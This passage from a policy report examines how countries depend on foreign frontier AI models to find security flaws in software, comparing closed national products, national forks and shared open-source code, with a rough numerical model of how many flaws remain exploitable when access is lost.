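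Countries do have some bargaining power, because they can threaten to build their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the possibility of the United States denying access to GPS led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and China to build another. American companies would rather sell to Europe than have it do the same with AI. This threat is weaker for AI than it was for satellites, because a navigation system stays useful for many years, while a model that falls a year behind may be little help against current attackers.

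Tuncdogan proposes that Britain build its own platform for finding flaws in code, which could send work to different models. Ordinary code would go to the best commercial model, and classified or highly sensitive code to an open-source or British model running locally. Organisations would use both kinds of model where they could and report where the local ones fell behind, so that the government would know what to improve.

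This would have worked well in June, when the platform could have switched to another model within hours. But the most sensitive code would be searched least effectively. A power grid's control software would go to the local model because a leak would be so damaging, but attackers with a better model would have the strongest reason to study that software. Tuncdogan's comparison reports would at least measure this gap, and a government could then decide for each program whether letting a foreign company see the code was the smaller risk.

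The cheapest of the Surrey recommendations, fixing basic security weaknesses, may also be the most effective. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a pound spent on those weaknesses currently buys more protection than one spent on training an advanced model.

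### Controlling the tool and controlling the code

Losing access to AI tools affects a government differently from losing office software, though governments often treat both as the same sovereignty problem. If Microsoft cuts off a ministry's email, work stops that morning. If Anthropic cuts off its model, the ministry's software keeps running and every flaw already fixed stays fixed, but the ministry can no longer find new flaws as quickly. How much that matters depends on who else is searching the same code.

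| Software the ministry uses | Who searches it with the best models | Effect of losing access to those models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed product, such as Microsoft Office | Its maker, a founding member of Glasswing | Little, since the American maker can keep searching |
| Shared open-source program, such as LibreOffice | Anthropic, coalitions and users in many countries | Limited, as long as others keep searching and send fixes upstream |
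| National fork of shared code | Others, for the shared parts; the national team, for its own additions | Serious for the national additions |
| National closed product | Its maker or the state, if either can get the models | Serious, since nobody else can search the source code |

Replacing foreign software with closed national products therefore makes a country more dependent on access to frontier AI, most of which is foreign. Shared open-source code reduces that dependence. Anthropic searched LibreOffice and reported its flaws without any European government needing an account. In August it set up a $35 million fund of free usage for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Public code also avoids the dilemma in Tuncdogan's proposal, because a ministry reveals no secret source code when it uses an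 American model to search LibreOffice.

The earlier model of ten countries gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the best AI lets each party find half of a program's 1,000 flaws, and a country that loses access finds 65% as many, the middle of the Indian estimate. If that country has its own program, an attacker who still has the best AI could use about 338 flaws instead of 250. If ten countries share the program and one loses access, the number would rise only from 0.5 to 0.7. If all ten lost access at once, as in June, it would rise to about 10.

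These figures assume that someone fixes every flaw the defenders find. At the 12% repair rate in Anthropic's ledger, losing the best model would raise the number of usable flaws in the country with its own program from about 470 to 480. A country that repairs so few flaws loses almost no protection when it loses the best model, and would gain more from hiring maintainers than from negotiating with Washington for access.
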